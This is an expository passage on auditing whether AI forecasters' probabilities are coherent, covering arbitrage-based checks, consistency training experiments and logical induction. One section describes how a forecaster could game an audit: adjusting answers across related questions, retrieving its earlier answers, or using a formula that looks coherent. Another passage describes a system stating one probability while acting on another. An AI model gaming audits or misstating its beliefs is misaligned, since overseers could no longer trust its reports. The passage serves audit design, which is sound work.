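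Andrews claims that no further check can fault answers that pass the complete test. This follows from de Finetti's theorem, which implies that some probability distribution produces all of those answers. A rational forecaster whose beliefs matched that distribution would give the same answers, so any test that classified them as irrational would wrongly fault that forecaster too.

The claim covers only the answers the forecaster has given. A new question, or an old one reworded, can still expose a contradiction. The claim also covers only what the forecaster states, not what it does. Suppose an AI system gives A (all remote office work by the end of 2035) a 30% chance, but invests its user's money as if the chance were 60%. Its stated forecasts could still be coherent. Andrews cites research by Yamin and others that found that the probabilities models stated didn't fully explain their decisions.

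Andrews suggests a test in which a model divides a budget among contracts that pay out in different futures, many times and at different prices. Using a theorem by Echenique and Saito, one can then check whether any single set of beliefs, combined with a single attitude to risk, could explain all the model's choices. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

### Certain about everything

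A forecaster who is certain of one detailed future passes every consistency check. Dragonevskiy's measurements suggest that something similar happens in practice. On checks such as paraphrase and conjunction, a model with 7 billion parameters had a median arbitrage profit of 0.0001 per dollar staked, compared with 0.024 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. But almost all of the larger model's answers were close to 0% or 100%, including those about invented people and objects, so at least part of its apparent consistency came from overconfidence.

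The same model still contradicted itself on facts it didn't know well. Its median arbitrage profit on negation and paraphrase checks was 0.43 for questions about which of two mountains is higher and zero for questions about capital cities. The average across all the checks didn't show this.

An auditor can detect this kind of false certainty by including questions that nobody has reason to answer confidently. Another small model in the study, SmolLM3, was rightly much surer about real things than invented ones. An audit of AI forecasts could ask which of two made-up startups will reach a milestone first. If a forecaster answers 99% with no information about either startup, its consistency doesn't come from understanding the world.

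### Training for consistency

Developers could use a consistency score to train models as well as to test them. Training on text alone won't necessarily make a model coherent, as Dragonevskiy shows with a simple theorem. Suppose half of all authors write that A will happen and half that it won't, and the believers write 60% of the enthusiastic texts and 40% of the sober ones. A model that imitates these texts perfectly will give A a 60% chance when the question sounds enthusiastic and 40% when it sounds sober. A larger model or more text wouldn't remove the contradiction, because both answers already match the texts exactly.

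Andrews proposes penalizing a model during training by the arbitrage profit a bettor could make against its answers. The penalty requires no outcomes or human ratings, shrinks smoothly as the answers become more coherent, and is zero only when they are fully coherent. But Andrews warns against making it a model's only objective, because coherent beliefs can still be terrible. Andrews also cites Lee and colleagues, who proposed rewarding forecasters for consistency, and Kim and colleagues, who trained models to revise their beliefs less predictably.

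Dragonevskiy's experiments show what can go wrong. They used a small model that gives probabilities for factual statements, such as which city is a country's capital. The basic training rewarded correct answers. One version added a penalty for contradictions between a statement and its negation, and between two ways of asking about the same statement. A later version also penalized the squared error on statements in the bets whose truth was known, so the model had to minimize

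error on facts + λ × bettor's profit + μ × (p − t)²,

where p is the stated probability, t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties.

| Training | Incoherence on negations | Correct on new facts | Correct on chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, facts only | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment, with penalty for contradictions | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
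| Second experiment, facts only | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment, with both penalties | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

In the first experiment, the penalty removed nearly all the contradictions on negations and about half of the incoherence between two ways of asking. But two of the four training runs produced models that did no better than chance on chains of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found that models failed either by answering about 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but were mostly unrelated to the truth. An auditor who looked only at the negation check would have rated all of these models as excellent.

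Eight of ten runs stayed accurate when known answers were included. The second experiment also saved the best version of the model from each run, which the first hadn't done, so the known answers may not be the only reason for the improvement. The method worked less well on the model with 7 billion parameters. Contradictions on negations disappeared, but in one of the four runs accuracy on new facts fell to 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

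In all ten runs, some of the gain carried over to a rule the model hadn't trained on, which covers comparisons such as "if X is higher than Y and Y is higher than Z, X is higher than Z". This is more encouraging than the result for ArbitrageForecaster, whose repairs didn't reliably help with other rules. But these experiments used simple facts and didn't test forecasts.

In the closest test with forecasts, Yuan and colleagues penalized both contradictions and inaccurate forecasts of known outcomes during training. The penalty for contradictions made no clear difference to accuracy. So it seems possible to train forecasters to be more consistent without making them less accurate, as long as the training also includes questions with known answers.

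Training a model to make consistent forecasts weakens consistency as evidence of accuracy. If a developer has trained a model to pass negation and paraphrase checks, an auditor learns very little from seeing it pass them. The auditor should ask which checks the developer trained on and test the model with others.

### Hiding contradictions from the auditor

A forecaster that sees several related questions can adjust its answers to make them consistent. The best-tested protection is to ask each question in a separate session, as Paleka and colleagues, Andrews and Sarkar, and others have done. This worked because their models had no memory of earlier questions. Forecasting agents that keep notes or search the web could find their own earlier answers, especially if a company has published them. An auditor would have to turn these features off, which might also make the forecasts worse.

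A forecaster can use a simple formula to give consistent answers across separate sessions. Suppose a model gives every AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving each year from 2027, if it hasn't arrived before. It would then give A a chance of 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% by the end of 2030 and 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% by the end of 2035. If asked for the chance that A won't arrive by the end of 2035, it would answer 39%. These answers agree across sessions without requiring any memory or knowledge of office work. But the formula would also give A, B (every occupation) and a much easier milestone the same 61% chance by the end of 2035. These forecasts are coherent but hard to believe, so the auditor would have to look at the implied probabilities as well as the strict rules.

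New checks make an audit harder to prepare for. Paleka and colleagues automated the writing of related questions, so an auditor can produce thousands of new ones for each audit. Dragonevskiy tried a new way of expressing negation and found that most of the benefit of training carried over, though some depended on the original wording. Nobody seems to have tested whether a forecaster trained on one set of checks would pass a new set equally well.

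A more aggressive protection would be a second model that looks for questions on which the forecaster is likely to contradict itself. Andrews suggests having it write new problems based on the forecaster's previous mistakes. Dragonevskiy tested a simpler version, in which a small network divided its stake among four bets that exploited real logical links and four that only appeared to. During training, the share it placed on the real ones rose from about 50% to 75%, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained against a perfect bettor. But this network only chose among statements that a program had already written, so an opponent that writes its own questions about AI in 2035 is still only a proposal.

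### Links that no forecaster could see

An opponent that can write any question can find contradictions that no forecaster could have avoided. For example, the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi has only one possible value, so a strictly coherent forecaster must give one digit 100% and the other nine 0%. But a sensible person who can't compute it gives each of the ten digits 10%.

The same problem arises with large sets of forecasts. Dragonevskiy notes that deciding whether such a set is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A forecaster with limited time, however good, can therefore miss some implications of its own forecasts. An ideal forecaster's forecasts would be coherent, but it is too strict to require this of a real one.

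In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more realistic standard called logical induction. They imagine a reasoner who sets a price each day for many mathematical statements and revises the prices as it proves new results. Traders bet against these prices, using any strategy a computer can run in a reasonable time. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader whose possible losses are limited can make unlimited profits over time.

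Suppose the reasoner kept giving a 20% chance that each digit of pi it hadn't computed yet was a 7. A trader could notice that only about a tenth of the digits are sevens and keep betting against them. To stop the trader's profits from growing forever, the reasoner would have to lower its probability towards 10%. It wouldn't have to know any digit in advance, and it could contradict itself for a while as long as it eventually corrected patterns that traders could exploit.

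Logical induction explains how a reasoner can be sensible without seeing every implication, but an auditor can't use it as a test. It allows any number of early mistakes, so no finite list of answers can violate it. A more practical test limits how many statements a bettor can combine to exploit the forecaster's contradictions. Dragonevskiy starts with bets on two statements at a time, such as a statement and its negation, then allows three, and so on. A forecaster who fails with two statements has missed something simple, while one who fails only with fifty may just have run out of time.

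Giving B a higher chance than A is a contradiction of the simple kind. Seeing it takes hardly any computation, so a forecaster who makes this mistake can't blame limited computing power.

### Mistakes that people and AI share

The most serious problem for forecasts of AI is a coherent bias that forecasters pick up from shared sources. Models learn from text that people wrote, and they search for news and expert opinions that human forecasters also read. If those sources predict slow progress, models and human forecasters may both predict it too, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

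Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A forecaster who gave AI a 5% chance of solving any of these problems and a 1% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis would have passed the implication check. Expecting AI to progress too slowly can also lower forecasts on other subjects. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

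Separate sessions and harder checks would not expose such a bias, because the forecasts contain no contradiction. Scoring short-term questions about AI might expose it, and an auditor could mix these into the audit and link them to the long-range ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will complete a month-long software project unaided by the end of 2028. It gives A a 45% chance if this happens and 15% if it doesn't, which makes 30% today. At the end of 2028, the auditor can score the forecast about the project and check whether the forecast for A has moved to about 45% or 15%, depending on the outcome. If it hasn't, the auditor can check whether the forecaster can point to other news that explains the difference.

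Training experiments have used questions with known answers to keep models accurate, but nobody seems to have tested whether such questions also make a consistency audit of long-range forecasts more reliable. They would help most with a bias that affects two-year forecasts as much as ten-year ones. A forecaster could still be right about software in 2028 and wrong about how much progress robots will make in learning electricians' work by 2035.
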